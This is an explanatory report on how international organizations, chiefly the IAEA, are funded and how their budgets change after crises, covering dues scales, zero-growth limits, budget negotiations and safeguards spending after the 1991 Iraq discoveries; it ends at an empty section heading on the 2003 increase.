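# How international organizations' budgets grow after crises

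## How international organizations get their money, and how to measure an increase

Governments create international organizations by treaty to do work across borders. The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with disease, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with nuclear power and inspects for hidden weapons work, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. These organizations cannot levy taxes, so they depend on what their member governments pay in. After a shock such as a reactor accident, an epidemic or a banking collapse, governments often ask one of them to do more. Sometimes they pay for the extra work, but other times they tell the organization to manage with what it has, or announce large sums that arrive late. These episodes also offer evidence about what governments might pay if an accident involving artificial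 intelligence led them to turn to an international body.

### Dues and gifts

Assessed contributions are the dues that member states must pay under the organization's treaty. Voluntary contributions are money that states or other donors, such as foundations, choose to give on top of any dues. Some voluntary contributions come without conditions, and UN accountants call these core contributions. Most are earmarked, which means the organization can spend them only on a purpose the donor has named.

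The UN system took in $67.6 billion in 2023, according to *Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system* (2024), from the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination. Earmarked gifts made up 61% of this revenue, dues 20% and core gifts 9%; the rest was other income, such as returns on investments. The mix varies widely among organizations. The World Food Programme collects no dues and took in $9.1 billion that year, about nine-tenths of it earmarked. The World Trade Organization got about nine-tenths of its $264 million from dues.

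A scale of assessments fixes each state's share of the dues. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, adopts a scale every three years, and many other organizations adapt it. According to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page, the current scale, for 2025–2027, starts from estimates of each country's gross national income, averaged over three and six years. Countries with heavy debts or low income per head then get a reduction. The General Assembly also caps each state's share at 22% of the budget, or 0.01% for the least developed countries, and sets a minimum of 0.001%.

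The IAEA adapts the UN's scale of dues. The United States, its largest payer, has a base rate of 25% instead of 22%, and the 21 smallest payers stay at the UN minimum. The IAEA reduces every other member's rate by a common factor so that the total is still 100%. *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) gives this factor as 74.979 ÷ 77.944, or about 0.962, so a country that pays 1% of the UN's dues has a base rate of about 0.96% at the IAEA. A further adjustment shifts part of the cost of safeguards (the inspections that check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons) from some developing countries to 32 other members. Members had to pay their 2026 dues within 30 days of the agency's letter or by the first day of the financial year, whichever came later.

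### One organization's budget

An organization's members vote on its regular budget and pay for it mainly through assessed contributions. Money outside the regular budget is extrabudgetary and in practice comes mostly from voluntary contributions. *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay 2016), a study of the IAEA's finances, divides the agency's 2016 resources into four parts that total €500.6 million.

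| Part | € million | Share | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, operations | 351.3 | 70% | All members, mainly through dues |
| Regular budget, capital | 8.0 | 2% | All members, through dues |
| Technical cooperation | 91.3 | 18% | Mostly members, by target shares that do not bind them |
| Other extrabudgetary money | 50.0 | 10% | Donors who choose to |

Capital money pays for buildings and large equipment. Technical cooperation brings nuclear techniques mainly to developing countries. Each member has a target share of the cost but can choose whether to pay it. Findlay calls these payments "assessed voluntary contributions". Gifts for protecting nuclear material against theft and terrorism go into the Nuclear Security Fund. It works as a trust fund, which is a separate account with its own purpose and rules, usually filled by voluntary contributions. The total leaves out help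 in kind, such as experts whose salaries a member state covers.

International organizations can depend heavily on donations even for work that their members call essential. In *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA planned €50.3 million of nuclear security work for 2026. The regular budget covers €7.3 million of that, and the agency still had to find donors for the other €43.0 million. The EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee that nuclear security relied too heavily on extrabudgetary money. An opinion column from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, describes some governments as holding the regular budget down as a matter of policy while paying separately for the programmes they consider vital.

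Many organizations set their budgets for two-year periods, called biennia. The IAEA does so in practice, although its members still formally approve each year's budget.

When a crisis brings new work, the money for it can come by five routes:

- The organization absorbs the work into a capped regular budget and takes the staff and cash from something else.
- Donors make earmarked gifts, often through a trust fund.
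- An emergency fund, which donors fill before the need arises, pays out when the next crisis begins.
- Members vote for higher dues, and every state pays more each year.
- Governments open credit lines, on which a lending organization can draw in order to lend to others.

### Why a headline increase can mislead

The most obvious mistake in measuring a budget increase is to ignore inflation. Nominal growth is the change in the amount of money, and real growth is the change in what that money can buy. If a budget rises by 2% while prices rise by 5%, its real value falls by about 2.9% (1.02 ÷ 1.05 − 1). The UN system's income rose in nominal terms from $67.6 billion in 2023 to $68.3 billion in 2024. *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, an article on the news site Devex, converts the 2023 figure to $69.6 billion in 2024 prices and reports a real fall of 1.9%.

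The loss also grows each year that a budget stays at the same cash figure. The IAEA proposed increases of 3.8% in both 2026 and 2027 to keep up with prices, but its members approved neither increase. On a regular budget of €442.1 million, that leaves the agency about €16.8 million short in 2026 and about €34.2 million short in 2027, because both increases are missing by then. Together, these make up the €51.0 million that the agency gives as its loss over the two years.

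Exchange rates can make a budget seem to grow when it hasn't, or hide an increase. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination converts every agency's accounts into dollars at the year-end rate. Converted this way, the IAEA's approved budget, which is in euros, fell from $466.9 million in 2020 to $415.9 million in 2022, then rose to $460.5 million in 2023. Most of the fall and recovery came from changes in the euro's value against the dollar, though members also increased the budget in 2023 to soften the effect of high inflation.

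Findlay describes an odder case, in which the estimate for the IAEA's technical cooperation money seemed to drop from €102.1 million in 2015 to €84.4 million in 2016. The agency had been calculating the figure in dollars and recording it as if a dollar were worth a euro. In actual euros, the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund had risen from €69.8 million to €84.5 million. The IAEA still draws up its regular budget at one euro to the dollar. For 2026 it billed its members €377.9 million plus $61.1 million, and its official total of €439.0 million adds the two amounts as if they were in the same currency.

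An increase may also be temporary. Earmarked gifts to WHO grew 50%, from $2.49 billion in 2019 to $3.73 billion in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. They stayed above $3.2 billion for two more years, then fell to $2.56 billion in 2023, only 3% above the 2019 level before adjusting for inflation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries, found a similar rise and fall on a larger scale in *Funding to the multilateral development system*. Money for the UN's development work peaked in 2022, partly because of the war in Ukraine, then fell by 2.8% in 2023 and by 9.8% in 2024.

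Growth in a regular budget tends to last longer because the next budget normally starts from the current one. In 2003, the IAEA's members granted a 10% increase that took effect in steps over 2004–2007. Findlay calls this increase "one-off", which is true of the decision, but the higher level became the base for later years.

Money counts as new only if it raises an organization's total, since an increase in one budget line may be money moved from another. In the IAEA's 2026 budget, the line for carrying out safeguards grows by €177,586, which could look like an increase for inspections. But the line for other verification work shrinks by the same amount, and the nuclear verification programme as a whole still gets €171.4 million. This transfer is tiny, but a large one would work the same way.

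But a budget total can change because of what it includes. The IAEA gives its total resources for 2026 as €758.9 million, about 50% more than the €500.6 million of 2016. About a quarter of the 2026 total, €187.6 million, is labeled "unfunded", meaning the agency has yet to find donors for that work. The regular budget grew by 23% in cash terms over the same ten years. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, is a more extreme example. Its approved budget in the UN-wide statistics falls from $9.2 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2022. UNHCR took in $6.1 billion in 2022, so the fall probably reflects a change in what the figure covers rather than a cut.

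Headline figures are most misleading when they describe lending. Money spent on salaries, travel, vaccines or equipment does not come back. Lending capacity is the amount an organization could have out on loan at one time, and it expects borrowers to repay so that it can lend the same money again. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, which finances farming in poorer countries, had a budget of $188.2 million in 2023. That figure covers the fund's running costs but not the financing it provides to countries.

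Suppose a lender costs $200 million a year to run and can lend $20 billion, and governments then open credit lines worth another $20 billion. Its lending capacity has doubled, but it may not have hired anyone. The governments have not given the money away either, since they have only promised to lend it if the organization asks, and they expect to be repaid. Dividing the new $20 billion by the $200 million would misleadingly suggest that the organization had grown a hundredfold.

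### Five measures

With those traps in view, five measures make it possible to compare a nuclear accident with, say, an epidemic.

The relative size of an increase is the new money per year divided by the organization's annual budget just before the crisis. Both figures must be annual, because a donor may announce a five-year total and a budget may cover two years. The percentage also depends on which budget is used as the divisor. An extra €10 million a year for the IAEA in 2016 would have equalled 2.8% of its regular budget, 2% of its total resources, or 20% of its extrabudgetary money outside technical cooperation. For credit lines, the only sensible divisor is the lending capacity before the crisis.

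Time to decision runs from the crisis to the formal decision to raise funds, and time to cash runs from the crisis to the first money that the organization can spend. The two can differ widely, and for a regular budget the calendar alone accounts for much of the wait. The IAEA's members approved the budget for 2016–2017 in September 2015, and Findlay notes that any real growth goes into the first year of a biennium. If a crisis had struck in October 2015, the ordinary timetable would have put the decision in September 2017, 23 months later, and the first new money in January 2018, 27 months after the crisis. Members can reopen a budget between these decisions, as they did at the IAEA for 2023. A single donor can move even faster because it does not need the other members to agree. The start of a crisis can also be hard to date, since an accident happens on a known day but an epidemic or a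 secret weapons programme may be months or years old before outsiders learn of it.

The share that recurs is the part of the increase that continues after the emergency ends. Earmarked gifts to WHO rose by $1,241 million between 2019 and 2020, and in 2023 they were $74 million above the 2019 level, so about 6% of the rise remained after three years. This is a rough estimate of the share that recurs, because gifts unrelated to the pandemic also changed. When the increase comes from higher dues, nearly all of it usually recurs, unless members later vote to cut the budget or inflation erodes its value.

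The share actually paid is the money received divided by the money promised or billed. It matters most for pledges, which are public promises that become cash only once the donor has signed an agreement and paid. It also matters for dues, although members are legally required to pay them. In 2023, IAEA members paid so late that the agency ran into "unprecedented liquidity challenges" and could not plan its work with any certainty, according to an IAEA budget paper for 2025.

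## Zero-growth budgets and how a regular budget is decided

An increase in dues usually lasts, which makes it the most valuable money a crisis can bring an international organization. It is also hard to win, because governments limit the growth of most regular budgets in the UN system. Under zero real growth, the budget rises only with prices, so it buys the same amount each year. Under zero nominal growth, the cash figure stays the same, so inflation reduces what it buys. Findlay reports that the IAEA has worked under zero real growth in most years since 1985. Governments that want dues to pay for new work at the IAEA must first persuade the largest payers to make an exception.

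Zero real growth lets a budget rise with inflation, while zero nominal growth freezes it in cash terms. The difference is small in a single year but large over ten. If prices rise 3% a year, a frozen budget after ten years buys 1 ÷ 1.03¹⁰, or 0.744, of what it bought at the start, a loss of about 26%. Members would then need a single increase of 34% to restore its purchasing power. The limit also determines how long a post-crisis increase lasts. An organization that gets a 10% increase and then returns to zero real growth keeps the full value of the increase. If it returns to zero nominal growth, 3% inflation erases the increase in a little over three years.

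### Where the limits came from

In 1964 the largest payers set up the Geneva Group to coordinate their positions on UN spending. Its members are governments that pay more than 1% of the dues. In 2016 it had 17 members, including Japan, Germany, Russia and Mexico. The United Kingdom and the United States are its permanent co-chairs. The group doesn't speak as a bloc at IAEA meetings, but its members coordinate their statements and sometimes lobby the agency's permanent staff together. According to APLN, they began by trying to contain the cost of rapidly growing membership. That pressure has continued at the IAEA, where nearly all the states that joined in the years before 2016 were small and poor, paid little and needed the agency's help.

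In the mid-1980s, Western governments pressed for zero real growth across the UN system. They wanted to stop budgets from rising every year and to make the organizations more efficient. Some organizations later had to accept zero nominal growth instead.

The US Congress took the stricter line in 1999 with the Helms–Biden legislation, which made zero nominal growth the US position for the UN as a whole and lowered the US share of dues to 22%. An American law can't bind other members, but this one carried weight because the United States was the largest payer. Congress exempted the IAEA, whose work it saw as vital to US security, from both the growth limit and the lower share. It explained in a later act that US payments to the agency should match the importance of its mission.

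The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN body for farming and food, had three zero-nominal-growth budgets in a row, which froze its budget in cash terms from 1996 to 2001, according to *Specialized Agencies and Other Bodies*, part of a US government report on its work in the UN in 2003. At 3% inflation, a budget frozen for six years would lose about 16% of its value. FAO's members allowed a minimal increase for 2002–2003, then adopted a budget of $749 million for 2004–2005 because inflation and the dollar's steep fall had made another freeze unworkable. The annual US payment rose by about 15%, from $72.5 million to roughly $83.3 million, but part of this only made up for the weaker dollar. FAO also delivered $211 million of emergency aid in 2003, almost all of it funded by voluntary contributions rather than the regular budget.

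### One budget round at the IAEA

A full round at the IAEA takes most of a year:

1. Late in the year before the vote, the secretariat reconciles its departments' bids and asks governments about their priorities and how large an increase they might accept.
2. Early in the new year, it briefs the members. Any government can ask to go through the draft line by line, and it is usually the large payers that do. The secretariat also meets the Geneva Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries.
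3. In May, the secretariat normally presents the draft to the Programme and Budget Committee, and serious bargaining begins.
4. If the talks stall, the chair of the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-member governing body, may appoint an ambassador to broker a deal. The Board may also set up a working group.
5. The Board usually votes in July.
6. In September, the General Conference, where every member has a seat, adopts the budget.

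The IAEA's Board of Governors and General Conference must each approve the level of the budget by a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2020). If all 35 Board members vote, 12 of them can block a budget. In practice, governments bargain until nearly all of them can accept the result.

In the first year of each biennium, they go through a shorter version of this to settle the budget for the second. In 1999 the General Conference adopted a treaty amendment that would have allowed a single vote for both years, but by 2015 only 57 members had ratified it and it needed 108. Payers therefore get a second chance to hold the budget down. The round for 2027 opened this way, with an informal committee meeting on 6 February 2026, as the G77's *G-77 and China statement* (2026) records. (The G77 is a bloc of developing countries.)

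In the 2009 budget round, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, asked for an 11% budget increase for 2010. President Barack Obama, who had promised during his campaign to double the agency's budget over four years, supported him. Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom wanted growth closer to zero, according to World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal*. Developing countries wanted more money for technical cooperation and were less keen to pay for nuclear security.

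The Board's chair asked a Romanian ambassador, Cornel Feruta, to find a compromise. In cables that later leaked, the US Mission to the UN in Vienna (2009) reported that a British diplomat had hinted at accepting about 5% but doubted that France and Germany would accept more than an adjustment for inflation. By the end of July, Feruta was on his third text, which offered 2.7% in real growth and 2.7% for price increases. The mission reported that he had cut the regular budget's contribution to a new fund for major investments to €0.1 million by relying on savings and on American and Japanese gifts. At the time, the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, needed about €80 million of improvements.

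The IAEA's Board accepted the budget deal on 3 August in a two-hour session that the US Mission to the UN in Vienna called "dreary". Negotiations had taken about six months, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Budget Gets Modest Boost*. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2010–2011* (2009) put the real increase at €8.1 million. The inspections programme got €1.2 million more, before adjusting for prices.

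### What directors general asked for and what they got

Most of the figures below come from Findlay. Those for 2026 come from the IAEA.

| Decided in | For | Asked | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2008 | 22%, for 2008–2009 | 2.8%, all for prices |
| 2009 | 2010 | 11% | 2.7% real growth plus 2.7% for prices |
| 2010 | 2011 | 11% | 3%, including 1% for prices |
| 2011 | 2012 | Just over 5% | 2.1%, including 1.1% for prices |
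| 2015 | 2016 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2026 | 3.8%, all for prices | Nothing |

In 2007 the Board turned down even a 4.6% increase for the first year. It's not entirely clear what ElBaradei had asked for. In *ElBaradei*, an Arms Control Today article from that summer, his draft for 2008 is nominally a zero-real-growth budget with a separate category for "essential investments". Findlay's 22% probably includes those investments, though neither source confirms it. The IAEA's *The Agency's Accounts for 2008* has a separate statement for the category, so it survived the negotiations.

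Most of the 11% increase that ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, requested for 2011 was for capital spending, which was to rise from €0.1 million to €30.3 million. The agency's preliminary plan for that year had day-to-day spending rising by just under 2%. The 2009 deal had put off the cost of buildings and equipment, which made the request a year later look extravagant. A working group negotiated the 2011 budget down, and the Board adopted the result on 11 June 2010, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update* (2010).

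Sources also disagree about the 2012 budget. The anti-nuclear group WISE reports a requested increase of 2.8% and an approved increase of 2.1%, plus 1.1% for prices. The sources may differ because only some count the price adjustment, but in both accounts the members cut the request.

The gap between the increases requested and those granted narrowed over these years mainly because the requests became smaller. The director general asked for 22% in 2007 and 1.7% in 2015, and Findlay reads the second figure as a sign of how little room the secretariat had left. Later requests are therefore a poor guide to what the agency needed, because it had learned to ask for less. Members have made exceptions to zero growth, most notably the 10% increase of 2003, which the US administration supported.

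### The payers' case

Payers defend the limits mainly as a cure for waste, since an organization whose budget grows every year has little reason to drop old work. At the IAEA, Canada, supported by Japan and others, argued that the agency should deal with its remaining inefficiencies before members considered real growth, and Findlay thinks they had some justification. Amano asked each department to cut its budget by 5% and then propose new projects to compete for the savings. The agency also spent less on travel and outside consultants. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN organizations are run, concluded that zero real growth had encouraged reform. But nobody knows how the agency would have performed with more money, and Findlay finds the limit's precise effect difficult to assess.

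Governments also find it hard to pay more abroad while they cut spending at home. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the British minister Bill Rammell told Arms Control Today that a major increase was "unrealistic". In 2013, automatic spending cuts in Washington led the US delegation to refuse even an adjustment for inflation, a harder line than its Geneva Group partners took. The delegation changed its position in July, and members reached a deal in early August.

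The secretariat often made it easier for the states that fund the agency to argue against budget increases. Findlay faults it for giving little evidence for its requests and not explaining how it prepared them. In 2007 a US official told Arms Control Today that the urgency of ElBaradei's case was "not proven", although the State Department had acknowledged that the agency needed more money.

Governments also disagree about what counts as growth. The United States has often suggested that "real growth" should mean spending beyond what the agency needs to meet its legal duties, especially inspections. Under that definition, dues could rise faster than inflation without breaking the zero-growth rule if more nuclear material came under inspection. Canada and Japan wanted a strict limit that allowed increases only for inflation. After a crisis, the American definition lets new obligations raise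 the budget, while the strict limit makes the agency pay for them by cutting something else.

### The secretariats' reply

IAEA officials answered that the limits had left the agency with worn-out equipment. A new laboratory costs a lot in one or two years and much less afterwards, so a cap on each year's increase tends to block it even when the agency could afford it over a decade. In its budget for 2010–2011, the secretariat explained that it had repeatedly postponed such projects because they would not fit into any single year's budget. ElBaradei said in 2007 that the laboratories were full of outdated equipment. The agency had to send environmental samples, which can reveal secret nuclear work, to a few outside laboratories. Its Seibersdorf site did not meet the agency's own safety and security recommendations.

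They also complained that gifts came with conditions. Donors choose what to pay for, which distorts the agency's priorities. Because the money is uncertain, the agency can often offer experts only one-year contracts, and few people will leave a good job and move to Vienna for a year's work. When others suggested loans or more donations in 2009, ElBaradei called the idea "a bastardization of an international organization". The agency still depends on donations. Voluntary contributions fell by 5.1% in 2025 to about €246 million, or 34.7% of its revenue, according to the G77's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2026).

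I find it telling that a 2012 study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, supported both sides.

The study found that zero real growth had damaged the agency's investment, its technical cooperation and its ability to respond to crises. Yet it advised against a larger regular budget until the agency had finished its reforms. Findlay, who cites the study, considers the limits a blunt instrument because an organization may respond by trimming everything a little without changing its priorities.

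### The limits in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA kept its budget to zero real growth in 2025, according to *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025*. A cash freeze followed for 2026 and 2027, and the secretariat left the price adjustment out of its 2027 draft from the start. If prices rise as the agency had assumed, its regular budget will buy about 7% less in 2027 than in 2025.

Few governments defended this in public when the committee met in May 2026. The EU said consecutive zero-nominal-growth budgets were unsustainable cuts in real terms, but supported the draft "in the spirit of consensus". The G77 insisted that two years without the adjustment set no precedent against the agency's method for calculating it. By June, members had paid their dues so late that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

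In December 2025 the UN General Assembly cut the regular budget rather than freezing it, approving $3.45 billion for 2026. The IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* describes this as a sharp reduction. Members still approved roughly $200 million more than the Secretary-General had proposed, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). The US delegate praised the budget as "leaner" and said his government expected further reforms in the 2027 and 2028 budgets.

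## IAEA safeguards after the 1991 discoveries in Iraq

Governments had held the IAEA's budget to zero real growth for years when the agency learned in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while agency inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments responded by giving the inspectors much wider powers, which they expected to cost almost nothing extra in the long run. They did not agree on a large increase in dues until 2003.

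### What safeguards missed

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons must report all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the state's accounts with what they find on site. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves between visits. These safeguards reveal little about material or buildings that the state has not declared.

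In *Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq* (1991), Blix told US senators that inspectors had found undeclared uranium enrichment programmes, on which Iraq had spent roughly a billion dollars or more, and documents from an advanced weapons programme. The agency already had a legal right to carry out "special inspections" beyond the declared sites, but it had never used that right to visit an undeclared location, mainly because nobody had given it information that pointed to one. It had inspected Iraq's research reactors only twice a year because it used the same schedule for every country. Blix thought more frequent visits might have deterred Iraq.

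He also said that savings made during seven years of zero real growth "may have affected the Agency's capability". The agency had about $60 million a year for safeguards and 200 inspectors for almost 1,000 installations. A bigger budget alone would probably not have exposed the hidden plants, because the inspectors did not know where to look. *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, attributed the failure in Iraq to a lack of access, information, member support and the right mindset. It found that tight budgets had caused other problems, leaving the agency unable to maintain or upgrade its equipment or meet its own inspection goals.

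### How the powers grew

Blix asked for intelligence from member states, free access to the sites it identified, and the Security Council's backing if a state shut inspectors out. The IAEA's Board of Governors first used its existing powers. In 1992 and 1993 it reaffirmed the right to special inspections at undeclared locations, using any information available, and required states to report the designs of new facilities earlier. It also set up a voluntary system for reporting exports of nuclear material and equipment. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) reports that 52 states and Taiwan had agreed to take part by 1998, and it gives the best account of the new system's expected cost.

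A more thorough review, Programme 93+2, began in 1993 and was meant to last two years, hence its name. It produced one set of measures that the agency could take under its existing legal authority and another that required new authority.

In 1995 the Board approved part 1, the measures that the agency could take under the safeguards agreements states had already signed. Inspectors could now take environmental samples wherever they already had access. Traces on equipment or in air, water and soil can show that somebody has enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Part 1 also included more unannounced inspections, questions about closed and planned facilities, and cameras and sensors that send data to the agency.

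Part 2 went beyond the existing agreements, so it needed a new one. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each state has to adopt for itself. A state that adopts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples at other locations too. By March 1998 seven non-nuclear-weapon states had signed, but only Australia had ratified.

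### The first years: a flat budget and unpaid dues

The IAEA published *The Agency's Budget for 1992* (1991) in August 1991, during the discoveries in Iraq. The agency kept its overall budget at zero real growth and requested no more for safeguards than in 1991. Some large new plants needed more inspection, but the agency offset this with lower workload estimates elsewhere and paid for some equipment with money from outside the regular budget, including $1.2 million left over from 1988.

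The inspections in Iraq had separate funding. They were carried out under Resolution 687, which set the UN Security Council's terms for disarming Iraq after the Gulf War, and Blix told the senators that special UN funds paid for them. According to Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, a British minister similarly said in February 1992 that the Special Commission, the UN body in charge of disarming Iraq, funded the agency's work there. He added that the IAEA's budget contained nothing for safeguards in the former Soviet republics, another large job the agency would soon face.

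*The Agency's Accounts for 1992* (IAEA, 1993) shows that the Iraq account received $1.6 million that year and spent $2.5 million, with money left from 1991 covering the difference. The accounts name only the United Nations as the payer, so they don't show which governments bore the cost. That spending equalled less than 4% of regular safeguards funding, but this probably understates the burden, since Blix said the size of the Iraq work was straining the entire agency.

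Meanwhile the agency could not spend its full regular budget. At the end of 1992 members still owed $30.2 million of the $197.5 million due for that year. Russia had paid none of its $19.7 million, which was about two-thirds of the shortfall. The IAEA therefore deferred $16.2 million of work, about 8% of what members had approved for its programmes. Safeguards accounted for $7.2 million of this, which was more than a tenth of the regular budget for safeguards and more than the $6.4 million in donations the agency received for safeguards that year.

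The agency was still authorized to do the deferred work in 1993 if the late dues arrived, so deferral could mean a delay rather than a loss. Of the $7.8 million deferred from 1991, the agency spent or committed $6.0 million during 1992, carried $0.6 million forward again and let $1.2 million lapse. But the delays were long, and at the end of 1992 the agency had committed nearly all of the $2.7 million deferred from 1991 for safeguards but paid out only $0.1 million.

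The external auditor, Canada's auditor general, doubted that the IAEA could keep cutting this way, because the cuts fell only on spending that managers could easily postpone, such as travel, consultants and equipment. He warned that the agency would soon run out of such items and suggested that it review its overall mix of spending, including whether to keep every post while postponing the staff's field travel. In the first full year after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA therefore had less cash for inspections than its members had voted, even though it had a stronger claim on their attention.

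### Why members expected the new system to pay for itself

Members wanted the system that came out of Programme 93+2 to be cost-neutral, meaning that once it was fully running, annual safeguards costs would be about the same as before, after adjusting for inflation. The agency would not recover what it spent on the transition.

In May 1996 the director general gave the Board a rough estimate that Parts 1 and 2 together would cost about $34 million over six years from 1997. The annual cost would be $5.3 million to $6.5 million, or 7–8% of the regular safeguards budget for 1997. From 1999 the agency would drop two-thirds of its interim inspections at nuclear power reactors, and by 2002 the savings would offset the added annual cost. Representatives of China, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom told GAO that they might accept some additional funding in the short term, on the expectation that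 later savings would offset it. Canada's representative thought the safeguards department might find the money by reviewing its own priorities.

GAO interviewed IAEA officials and governments in 1997 and 1998 and doubted that the savings would appear. Its most serious doubt was whether the agency could drop reactor inspections. To do so, the agency had to credibly assure its members that a state had no hidden programme, and environmental samples that find nothing don't prove that. Members also disagreed about when to start. Canada wanted the agency to begin planning for fewer reactor inspections right away. US officials wanted to keep the old inspections until the new methods had been proven over several years, which GAO thought wise. The United States therefore supported zero real growth but opposed a quick end to the inspections, even though the savings from ending them were supposed to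 make zero growth possible.

Remote monitoring was another uncertain source of savings. The IAEA estimated in 1995 that installing it at 79 facilities in Canada, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan would save $2.3 million a year in inspection effort. The equipment would cost about $6.25 million to install and $1 million a year to run. If the savings estimate leaves out the running costs, the net gain would be $1.3 million a year, and the equipment would take nearly five years to pay for itself. Camera failures would reduce that gain, because each one would require extra visits to re-establish what was there. Inspectors' salaries made up 58% of direct inspection costs in 1996, and one of the agency's safeguards directors said the agency would still need many of the same people to analyze the data.

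The new powers created more work, because staff had to read longer declarations and check them against other sources. In its draft budget for 1999–2000, the agency added five inspectors for work under the Protocol and expected existing staff to absorb analysis equivalent to six full-time jobs. Each environmental sample cost $2,700 to $4,000 to analyze, and the United States was paying for nearly all of this analysis.

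GAO recommended a long-term plan with a total cost, a schedule and criteria for retiring old inspections. The State Department and other US agencies objected that governments might use the plan's deadlines to force out old measures to save money before the new ones had proved effective. The IAEA's head of safeguards said that work under the Protocol would depend on judgement in each case and didn't suit fixed milestones. Both objections have some merit, but without a plan nobody could tell whether the system was on course to be cost-neutral. The agency's draft suggests that it expected to rely more on extrabudgetary money. Between 1998 and 2000 the regular safeguards budget would rise only from $79.1 million to $80.1 million in 1998 dollars, while extrabudgetary money would go from $13.7 million to $21.5 million in 1999 and $18.7 million in 2000.

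### What safeguards received from 1989 to 1997

GAO put together the agency's safeguards budgets for these years, in millions of dollars at the prices of each year.

| Year | Regular budget | Extrabudgetary | Total | US share of extrabudgetary | US share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 52.7 | 3.8 | 56.4 | 55% | 29% |
| 1990 | 54.2 | 5.6 | 59.9 | 58% | 30% |
| 1991 | 57.1 | 4.3 | 61.4 | 60% | 30% |
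| 1992 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 66.1 | 74% | 32% |
| 1993 | 64.9 | 8.9 | 73.8 | 69% | 33% |
| 1994 | 68.1 | 6.8 | 74.9 | 67% | 31% |
| 1995 | 72.2 | 14.0 | 86.3 | 84% | 37% |
| 1996 | 74.7 | 8.5 | 83.1 | 57% | 31% |
| 1997 | 78.3 | 19.5 | 97.8 | 87% | 39% |

From 1991 to 1997 the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards rose 37% in nominal terms, from $57.1 million to $78.3 million. More than half of that increase was inflation. According to GAO, the budget rose 17% in 1997 dollars, from $69.3 million to $80.9 million, or about 2.6% a year. The two figures for 1997 differ because GAO converted the large part of the budget that was in Austrian schillings at a different exchange rate.

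The regular safeguards budget grew by less than 1% in real terms between 1989 and 1991, and its main growth came after the discoveries in Iraq. Iraq was one reason for it to grow. Another was the amount of nuclear material under safeguards, which rose by 80% between 1989 and 1996 as Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and the newly independent Soviet republics came into the system and the United States added surplus material from its weapons programme. The agency kept up partly by becoming more efficient, cutting its cost for each "significant quantity" (roughly the amount needed for one bomb) by 28% in real terms.

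Recorded extrabudgetary gifts more than quadrupled, from $4.3 million to $19.5 million, with the United States giving 87% of the 1997 total. But the agency can record a gift in one year and spend it over several, and the recorded amounts were erratic, falling by two-fifths in 1996 and then more than doubling. Spending from gifts is a better guide to how much more work they paid for. It doubled from $5.3 million in 1991 to $10.7 million in 1997, both in 1997 dollars.

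The US share of the total grew from 30% to 39%, although its share of the regular safeguards budget stayed at 28%. In 1997 the United States gave about $7 million through a long-running technical support programme and another $7 million for equipment. It also gave help in kind worth about $16.5 million, which the table leaves out. In 1998 the IAEA's head of safeguards said that the agency could not afford to replace its obsolete surveillance systems without American gifts. The United States was paying for much of a transition that members had expected to be cost-neutral.

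### Whether other programmes paid

If the regular budget was flat in real terms while safeguards grew, other programmes had to shrink, but the loss seems to have been small. Safeguards received 33.9% of the money that members approved for the agency's programmes in 1992, and verification, its successor heading, received 36.5% in 2003. On that assumption, the remaining programmes lost about 4% of their purchasing power over those eleven years. This estimate is rough because the agency rearranged its budget headings in between.

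GAO's figures suggest larger cuts to other programmes. If the total budget stayed flat, a 17% real increase in a programme that takes a third of it would reduce the others by 8% or 9%. However, GAO calculated real growth only for safeguards, and it measured prices differently from the agency, which used actual price changes for its purchases and expected salary increases. The agency's method gives lower real growth. Other programmes probably lost a few percent, and the figures don't show which lost most.

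Most developing countries valued technical cooperation at least as highly as inspections and insisted on a balance between the two, so technical cooperation did not clearly lose out to safeguards. In 1997 the IAEA spent $93.2 million on safeguards and $90.2 million on technical assistance, counting both dues and voluntary contributions. A State Department official told GAO that any increase for safeguards would politically need an equal increase elsewhere in the budget, doubling the cost. The department agreed that both the balance and the policy of zero real growth were worth reexamining. But it worried that an exception for the IAEA would weaken the American case for zero growth at other organizations, and that paying the IAEA more would mean seeking cuts elsewhere.

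### The 2003 increase

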